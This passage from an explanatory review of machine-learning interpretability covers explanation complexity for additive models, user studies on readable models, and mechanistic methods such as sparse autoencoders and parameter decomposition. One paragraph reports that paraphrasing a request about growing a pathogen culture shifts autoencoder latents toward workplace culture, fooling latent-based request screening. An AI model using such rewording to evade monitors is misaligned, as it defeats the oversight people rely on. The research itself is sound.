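A program can avoid this difficulty when the numbers are small. Sixty numbers with up to three digits have fewer than 60,000 possible totals, so a program can go through the numbers one by one and record which totals are possible. The problem is therefore hard for two linear models only when the weights have many digits. With many linear models, it is hard even when the weights are simple, as with the small trees above.

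### Additive models

An additive model also combines many parts, but it adds their outputs instead of counting votes. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this often makes explanations easier to compute. Its method for finding sufficient reasons depends on how far each term could fall.

Suppose a model classifies a patient as high-risk if the total is at least zero, and one patient's total is 1.0. The intercept is −0.8, and the terms are:

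| Feature | Term for this patient | Lowest possible value | Possible fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | +0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Temperature | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Heart rate | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wheezing | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

If heart rate, blood pressure and wheezing all took their worst values, the total would fall by 0.9 and stay above zero. If temperature could change as well, the total could fall by 1.6. Age and temperature are therefore a sufficient reason, and no other sufficient reason is as short. In general, a program can find the smallest reason by keeping features fixed, starting with those that could lower the total most, until the others can no longer change the prediction.

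In this example, age and temperature also have the largest terms, but the two rankings can differ. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowers the predicted risk. A patient without asthma has an asthma term close to zero, so asthma would rank near the bottom of a list of contributions. But if having asthma could bring the total below the threshold, the absence of asthma may have to be part of the sufficient reason.

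The method is fast only if the program can find the lowest value of each curve, so the difficulty depends on the type of input and the type of curve:

| Question | Few possible values, any curve | Wide or continuous range, smooth curves | Wide or continuous range, neural networks or boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
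| Can this feature ever alter a decision? | Hard | Easy if continuous, otherwise hard | Hard |
| How does a numerical prediction divide among the features? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How does a yes-or-no decision divide among the features? | Hard | Hard | Hard |

If a feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all. If its curve is smooth and made of cubic pieces, the program can calculate the turning points. A neural network with one input can be much harder to handle, because each layer can double the number of peaks in the curve. With 30 layers, there could be hundreds of millions of peaks.

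So the hard cases are unlikely to be models that people can read. Nobody could understand a graph with hundreds of millions of peaks, and a computer can usually search a curve that is simple enough to read from a plot. The result for boosted trees also has little relevance to the explainable boosting machines that people use, because finding the lowest entry in their lookup tables is trivial.

### When a readable term never matters

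It can be hard to tell whether a feature ever affects a decision, even with a simple model. Consider one that predicts yes if

4a + 4b + c ≥ 4

where each feature is 0 or 1. The weight on c is 1, but c never changes a decision. Without it, the total is 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 to any of these does not take it across the threshold.

With many features, one must know whether the other terms can add up to a total just below the threshold, which is again similar to the subset-sum problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that the question is coNP-complete when features have only a few possible values. It is easy to answer for smooth curves with continuous inputs, because the total can then take every value between its minimum and maximum. If the model makes both predictions, any feature whose curve is not flat can therefore change some decision.

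The last two rows of the table concern Shapley values, the numbers that SHAP assigns to the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is fixed, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be fixed one at a time. If an additive model predicts a number and the features are independent, this is the height of the feature's term minus the term's average, which a centred graph already shows. For a classifier, the log-odds are much easier to divide among the features than the yes-or-no decision, because a term's effect on the decision depends on how close the other terms come to the threshold.

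Bassan and colleagues suggest making hard cases easier by dividing the inputs into a few ranges or by rounding the model's coefficients. Rounding helps for the same reason that small numbers make the subset-sum problem easier. But either change can alter some predictions, so the explanations are only reliable for the modified model.

These results cover additive models without pair terms, and Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to future work. With pair terms, the age that minimises one term may not minimise another, so a program can no longer find each term's worst value separately.

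### Hard problems and human understanding

All the hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, and concern the worst case. They imply that no algorithm is fast for every ensemble, but one may still be fast for most of the ensembles that hospitals or banks use. For example, researchers have translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and used general-purpose solvers to find sufficient reasons.

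Estimating how often a prediction stays the same when some features vary can be much easier than calculating it exactly. A program can try random values for those features, and with 10,000 independent trials the estimate is usually within one percentage point. This works for any model that computes predictions quickly. Random trials would probably miss a single exception among a billion billion inputs, which may not matter to a doctor but could matter if someone is deliberately looking for an input that fools the model.

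Sufficient reasons have a related weakness, since they must hold even for inputs that never occur. The spam filter's reason has to exclude emails with hundreds of unlikely words, and a reason for a medical prediction may have to exclude impossible combinations of symptoms. One of Izza and colleagues' algorithms for trees can accept rules about which combinations are possible, which can make some reasons shorter because there are fewer cases to exclude.

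Computational complexity also measures only how much work a computer has to do. Measuring how well people understand the result requires experiments. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for trees in general, but anyone can find it for Breiman's tree in a minute. The spam filter's sufficient reason is easy to compute, but it lists 994 missing words, and few people would want an explanation that long.

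## Do people understand a model better when they can read its parts?

In most experiments on this question, people try to work out a model's output, which tests simulatability. In a few, they try to say what a single weight or curve does, which comes closer to testing decomposability. Others measure whether people rely on a model or notice its mistakes, and so test neither property.

### Working out the output

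For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them three small models that answer yes or no: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The inputs were two to five numbers with names like a and b. Participants worked out a model's answer for one set of inputs, then its new answer when one of the numbers changed.

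The tree came as a flow chart. For the other two models, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried:

| Model | Correct on the original inputs | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
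| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the third. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, about 54% of the participants could run the tree on the original inputs, compared with 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. There is no clear evidence that, after the change, people did better than chance with the network.

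The question about the changed input should be easy for anyone who can read a weight. One of the worksheets multiplies a by 0.2, so if a falls by 10, the total falls by 2, and the answer changes only if the total crosses zero. Participants didn't need to redo the other multiplications. They could see their earlier calculations and spent much less time on this question, but they got it right no more often. Some probably carried over a mistake from the original calculation, and nobody had taught them the shortcut.

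The tree had an advantage because following arrows requires no multiplication. The experiment also provides little evidence about decomposability and is mainly a test of simulatability, because its inputs, called a and b, are as meaningless as V1 in the bank's model.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation. In one of their trees, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. For trees, people's accuracy fell as the count rose, but the other models showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. Only the networks required that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations. Slack and colleagues also describe six earlier experiments by Lage and others, with 900 people in total, on models made of rules. People took longer over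 more complex rules, but the complexity had no significant effect on how often they were right.

### Two weights or eight

Arithmetic matters less if people only have to estimate the output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. In the first two experiments, another group had no model. All participants saw the same apartments, and those with a model saw the same predictions.

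The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practiced on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately, which supports the idea that a short, visible model is easier to simulate. People who saw eight weights did worse than even those who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results, though the researchers had not planned the analysis of the eight-weight group in advance. Each of the eight weights was as easy to read as each of the two, so readable parts alone were not enough to help people simulate the model.

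The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who had a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than people who had none. Among those who had a model, people who could see its weights stayed closer to its prediction than people who could not, so they corrected less of the error. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

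Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. Their other two experiments support this explanation. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its errors better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

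The mistake would also have been hard to find by reading the weights. A value of $350,000 per bathroom may be reasonable for ordinary apartments. The model went wrong because it had no term for the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, and checking the existing terms one at a time will not reveal that one is missing. The asthma term was easier to catch because it looked wrong on its own.

On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by accepting its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people followed a model with two visible weights no more closely than one with eight hidden weights. These experiments tested simulatability and how people used predictions, but the researchers did not ask participants what any weight meant.

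### An attempt to measure decomposability

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* is unusual because its survey was meant to measure decomposability as well as simulatability. The researchers generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and asked about them online, advertising the survey at their universities and on social media. Each of the 334 respondents answered four questions about each property, giving 2,672 answers in total.

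Some of the simulatability questions asked for the output of a formula, such as this one for x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28:

(5x1 + 1)/cos(x2 − 3.14)

The numerator is 41 and the denominator is the cosine of 3.14, or about −1, so the correct answer of the four options is −41. In other simulatability questions, people had to pick the graph that matched a formula.

The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves when one variable moves through a range and any others stay fixed. One example was this formula, for x between −1 and 1:

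5 × √sin(x − 3.14)

Respondents had to say whether the formula is bounded (stays within finite limits) and whether it always has a value. At x = −1 the sine is about 0.84, and the result is about 4.6. At x = 1 the sine is about −0.84, which has no real square root. The formula never exceeds 5, so it is bounded, but it does not always have a value.

This is a reasonable test of whether someone can follow the effect of one variable, but it does not quite test Lipton's criterion. A respondent who understands the parts might still get the question wrong, for example by knowing that a sine stays between −1 and 1 and that a negative number has no real square root, but failing to combine these facts. The variables also have no meaning outside the formula, so the survey cannot test whether people find an input intuitive.

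When the researchers analysed the answers, they pooled both kinds of question on the assumption that they were equally good measures of interpretability. They grouped formulas with similar structures, multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

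The size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots, are nested when one acts directly on the result of another, as in the example above. According to this model, adding a sine increases a formula's difficulty much more than adding a plus sign does, and nesting increases it further. The model explains about half of the variation in the scores.

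The published analysis by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues combines the simulatability and decomposability questions into one measure, so it doesn't show how well people did on each kind. If people got 80% of the simulatability questions right and 40% of the decomposability questions, the combined figure would be 60%, the same as if the two rates were reversed. Readers might be able to calculate separate rates from the public repository, which lists the survey results and the formulas for both kinds of question.

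### What one weight does to a risk

A more direct way to test a part is to ask what happens when a single feature changes. In logistic regression, the answer depends on the starting point, because the weights act on the log-odds. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob. Both want to know what happens to their risk if a feature with a weight of 1.61 goes up by one unit. Since exp(1.61) is about 5, the change multiplies their odds by 5:

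| | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk before | 10% | 25% |
| Odds before | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 35.7% | 62.5% |

If the model classifies a risk of 50% or more as high, Bob becomes high-risk and Alice does not. Both received the same explanation, a weight of 1.61, but neither could work out the outcome without converting the risk to odds and back.

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line:

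risk = 0.5 + log-odds/5.2

Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. The weight of 1.61 becomes 1.61/5.2 = 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points to each person's risk. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 41% for Alice and 56% for Bob. But the straight line also changes the starting risks, to about 8% for Alice and 29% for Bob, so the new model would predict about 39% and 60%. Either way, only Bob becomes high-risk.

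The researchers compared the two versions by surveying people who work on AI at the bank JPMorgan. They invited 101 people and got usable answers from 36. Each of the six main scenarios showed a logistic regression with two features and its linearised version. Participants saw the weights, an input and the resulting outputs. One feature then changed, and they had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much.

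Participants were somewhat better at predicting the direction of the change with the linearised model than with logistic regression, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A small difference makes sense because the sign of a weight gives the direction in both models. For the size of the change, the advantage was between 23 and 50 points. Most answers were correct with the linearised model, while the most common answer with logistic regression was "don't know", followed by wrong answers.

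Survey participants had to work out from three practice scenarios what kind of model the weights belonged to, so the results don't show that experts would fail if they knew they were looking at a logistic regression. The survey is still one of the closest tests of whether people can interpret a single parameter. It suggests that people can read a weight's direction without being able to tell how much the weight matters.

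Participants did not necessarily notice how much better they were doing. When Dervovic and colleagues asked which model was easier to use, 13 people chose the linearised model and one chose logistic regression, but the most common answer was "neither".

Linearising reduces ranking accuracy only slightly. On data about loans and bankruptcies, the AUC fell by 0.003 or less for each of the three types of model converted. The probabilities can change more, because any risk below about 7% becomes 0% and any risk above about 93% becomes 100%. On data from one lender, this happened to about 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models. A hospital that used such a model to decide which pneumonia patients to send home could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk. For these patients, a feature's weight would also overstate its effect, because part of any increase in the score only brings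 it back up to zero.

### Reading curves and heat maps

A curve takes more effort to read than a weight, and some curves take much more than others. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, showed 144 shape functions to 57 people who had passed a short test on reading line graphs. Participants rated the mental effort each curve required on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning the points where the curve stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse:

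effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

This formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The first kink adds almost a full point, while the twelfth adds only about 0.1. Kruschel and colleagues applied three algorithms to the same feature and got curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, for which the formula predicts effort ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. When additive models are about equally accurate, a developer could therefore reasonably choose the one with the fewest kinks. The formula is less reliable for individuals. When people said which of two curves took more effort, its predictions matched their answers 75% of the time and contradicted them 16% of the time, with ties in the remaining cases.

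Kruschel and colleagues studied one part at a time, as decomposability requires, but they measured how hard a curve feels to read. The plots had no labels or context, so participants could not judge whether a curve made sense. The researchers mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort, which suggests that the ratings reflect a real difficulty.

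How a model presents an interaction also affects what people can read from it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tested this in an online study with 25 people. They answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals, two using the method's separate curves for conditions such as working days and days off, and two using a single curve plus heat maps.

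They got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. Most of the difference came from the question of how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals. Ten people answered it correctly with the curves and three with the heat maps. On the other question, 17 people were right with the curves and 14 with the heat maps. The 13 participants who considered themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better than the rest with the heat maps.

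The comparison was not entirely fair, because everyone used the separate curves first, after instructions and five warm-up questions on a simpler model, and the heat maps had no such warm-up. But participants had already seen questions about bicycle rentals when they reached the heat maps, which may have helped them. With only 25 people and two questions, the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even in the better format, almost half the answers about a single feature were wrong, although the 2013 argument for pair terms was that people can read each one as a heat map.

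People can also trust a plot without reading it correctly. In a 2020 study of data scientists, Harmanpreet Kaur and others found that many of them trusted plots of this kind too much. Dervovic and colleagues cite this work as evidence that experts also misinterpret explanations.

### Does seeing the curves change what people do?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use a model more if they can see its curves. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use an additive model whose predictions were off by about 80 rentals on average. Roughly half the participants saw the model's six curves.

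Some participants could change the model's predictions freely. The other 180 had to decide beforehand whether to use the model. Of those who saw the plots, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Permission to adjust each prediction by up to 50 rentals had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

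Across all 280 people, the average error was 109 rentals with the plots and 116 without them. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the researchers estimate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 1,300 participants. The plots may therefore have a small benefit or none.

It is also unclear why the plots had so little effect. Participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and Bohlen and colleagues did not measure how closely people studied them. Some participants may have ignored or misread the plots, while others may have understood them and still preferred their own judgement. These explanations cannot be distinguished because the experiment measured only reliance.

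### Predicting a decision and naming the rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of understanding separately, although not with readable model parts. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band highlighted the stretch but did not show which of the two to look for. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, then described in their own words how they thought the AI classified the graphs.

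For some groups, the researchers moved the band so that it only partly covered the relevant stretch:

| Overlap between band and relevant stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some people predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern. A few of them may have recognised the peaks and valleys but been unable to describe them. Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the band was in the right place. Correct predictions and high ratings are therefore unreliable substitutes for asking people what they think a model does.

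Experiments on readable models rarely test whether people understand a model better when they can read its parts. They give fairly good evidence that people can work out the output of a small tree more often than that of a small neural network, and that seeing a linear model's two weights helps people predict its output. They give little evidence that readable parts improve people's decisions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a case where visible weights made an error harder to correct. But most participants were laypeople who had a few minutes with an unfamiliar model. None of the experiments tested the use that mattered most in the pneumonia project, where experts reviewed the model's terms before anyone relied on its predictions.

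To find out whether people understand a model's parts without understanding the whole, an experiment would have to ask about both. It could use Breiman's heart-attack tree and the variant that has the same tests but predicts death if either the age test or the tachycardia test indicates it. Participants would first explain each test, then predict the outcome for a 70-year-old with a normal heartbeat under each tree. Someone who explained every test correctly but gave the same prediction for both trees would understand the parts but not how they combine.

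## Can a neural network be understood part by part?

Both units in the staircase network had a plain meaning. Larger networks use the same simple calculations, but they fail Lipton's criterion because few of their weights and neurons (units) have a meaning that a person could state.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how rare meaningful weights are in language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. They then had another language model use those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere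 else undid at most 25%.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text it was written for, but only 0.4% had one that passed reliably on new text. Even these rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Superposition

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", not just an input variable.

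Elhage and colleagues also use the word decomposability. They call a network's activations (the numbers its neurons output) decomposable if one can describe them in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on each other. A feature may correspond to a direction (a fixed pattern across many neurons) rather than to a single neuron.

Two neurons can store three features, A, B and C, if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

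| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read off a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and C also gets −0.5. These false readings are called interference. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes them, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), gives the general formula:

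h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features, W contains their directions, h is the neurons' activations and x′ is the list of readings. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, all zero in this example.

If A and B are both active, the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The nonzero readings correspond to the right features, but at half their strength. If all three features are active, their contributions cancel, so both neurons and all three readings are at 0. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active independently in 5% of inputs, two or more are active together in only 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is active half the time.

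Neuron 1 has no meaning of its own here. A value of −0.5 can come from B or C, and a value of 0.5 can come from A with B, A with C, or A alone at half strength.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two neurons. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger networks have room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

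If real networks work this way, they may have readable parts other than their neurons or weights. Researchers have looked for such parts in the activations and in the weights, and have also trained networks to have weights that are easier to read. They have to find these parts before they can name them, whereas in a concept bottleneck model people choose the concepts beforehand.

### Sparse autoencoders

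A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of directions:

activations ≈ b + f1d1 + f2d2 + ... + fmdm

Each d is a direction, and each f, called a latent, is the amount of that direction in the current input. There are usually many more latents than neurons, but nearly all latents are zero for any one input. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on active latents. In the example with three features, an autoencoder with three latents could rewrite the activations −0.5 and 0.87 as "B". People or other language models then name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

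Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would yield a complete list of a model's features, none of which could be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both parts of this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The layer has 768 activations per token, and the autoencoders have between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which about 35 to 44 are active at a time.

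Inserting latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If the smaller one already has the same information, the sum includes it twice and the error rises. If the error falls, the smaller one was missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Inserting latents without a close match tended to reduce the error.

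To test whether an autoencoder's latents can be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the pieces account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction is not simply the sum of its pieces.

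The penalty on active latents helps explain why latents combine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents uses two for a blue square, "blue" and "square". One with nine latents can have a separate latent for each combination and use only one, which lowers the penalty. Both sets of latents describe the same activations, just as different main effects and pair terms can describe the same additive model. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

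Rewording a sentence can also change which latents are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, attacked the autoencoders of several language models with paraphrases and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym left about 11 of the 20 unchanged in GPT-2 and 17 or 18 in the newer Gemma 2 2B, on average across layers. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5 unchanged in GPT-2 and 14 in Gemma. In one example, the latents for a request about growing a pathogen culture changed to ones about workplace culture, which could mislead someone who uses latents to screen requests.

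Some of these changes are not errors, since a faithful description has to change when the model's calculation does. A dictionary synonym may not fit the context, and Ladner and Althoff found that even the one-word replacements changed the underlying model's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

### Parameter decomposition

An autoencoder describes the results of a network's calculations but does not show how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, which the method writes as a sum of simple matrices:

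W ≈ u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + ... + uCvCᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that each of these pieces reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. For example, if v is (1, 1) and u is (2, 0), then for the input (3, 1) the piece reads 3 + 1 = 4 and writes 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). For the input (1, −1), it reads zero and writes nothing. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

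There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), the decomposition has to meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing any combination of the pieces that an input does not need leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

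Because the requirement covers "any combination" of pieces, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as needed. If one adds 5 to the output and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. The same requirement rules out a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example. Each piece could give the right output for its own example, but keeping some of the others as well would make the output wrong.

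Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. published the first versions of the method in 2025 and tested them mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. During training, their program searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage.

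The result has about 10,000 active pieces, and processing an average token requires 205 of them. One piece responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to "it". Attention layers, which move information between tokens, are divided by design into units called attention heads, but many of the pieces in these layers are spread over several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to eight times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed. In transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the number available. Parameter decomposition therefore seems less sensitive to the arbitrary choice of size that Leask and colleagues criticised.

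Readable pieces can also be edited, like the terms of an additive model. One piece responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but it had side effects on other text. A standard retraining method had fewer when given 947 examples. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they picked an unusually easy case, because the model has several pieces that deal only with emoticons.

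### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network so that its own weights are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't mix features as easily.

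They trained these models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit (set of connected parts) that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no role in this explanation.

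In another task, the model has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is nested inside another, "]]". The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and predicts "]]" if the average is above a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts "]]". If the list goes on to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model wrongly predicts "]".

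Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the full model did make it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence for their explanation, because they had not used those inputs to find the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test of single weights to one of Gao and colleagues' models, and to a sparse and a dense (ordinary) model trained on simple stories. These are the shares of non-zero weights with a rule that held up reliably on new text:

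| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse model trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the weights that remain still have no short description.

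Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, according to Gao and colleagues, who don't expect to train leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

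### How much of the network do the parts reproduce?

One way to check an explanation is to run the network with only the parts the explanation includes. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bushnaq and colleagues' full model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts but without the small remainder the parts don't capture, and 2.94 with only the parts marked as needed for each token.

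The difference of 0.23 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about a fifth lower. The original model had the same loss after 12% of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents raised the loss to the level GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such comparisons between models are rough.

The autoencoders of Leask and colleagues recover between 91.5% and 98% of the loss. This seems much better, but the percentage is measured relative to a model in which all activations at that layer are set to zero, which ruins its predictions. If the loss is normally 3 and rises to 13 with the zeros, an autoencoder that brings it down to 3.2 has recovered 98%, even though a gap of 0.2 can separate a fully trained model from one whose training is far from finished.

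The average loss also doesn't show which behaviour is missing. A part that matters only for rare inputs could be missing from the explanation with almost no effect on the average.

The pieces marked as unneeded can still affect the model's predictions. Removing the most harmful combination found in a 20-step search changed the predictions moderately, but removing the one found in a 320-step search changed them beyond recognition. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but doubt it should be perfect, because a long enough search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice.

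Some parts do combine simply. After "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 54.7% to the closing bracket ">". Bushnaq and colleagues removed two of the pieces involved:

| Pieces removed | Probability of ">" | Fall in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.7% | 0 |
| First | 15.8% | 1.86 |
| Second | 24.3% | 1.32 |
| Both | 4.6% | 3.22 |

In log-odds, the effects of removing the two pieces separately add up to 3.18, almost exactly the effect of removing both together. But other pieces matter too. An explanation with 14 pieces gives the right prediction when all the others are off, but fails if an adversary can turn some of them back on. The model also gives some probability to ">" two tokens earlier, right after "u". An explanation of that prediction built to withstand such interference has 162 pieces.

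Even this larger explanation shows only how strongly the pieces influence one another. Nobody can calculate the model's output from it without running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider their explanations incomplete and plan to study how the pieces combine inside the neurons.

### Several explanations of one network

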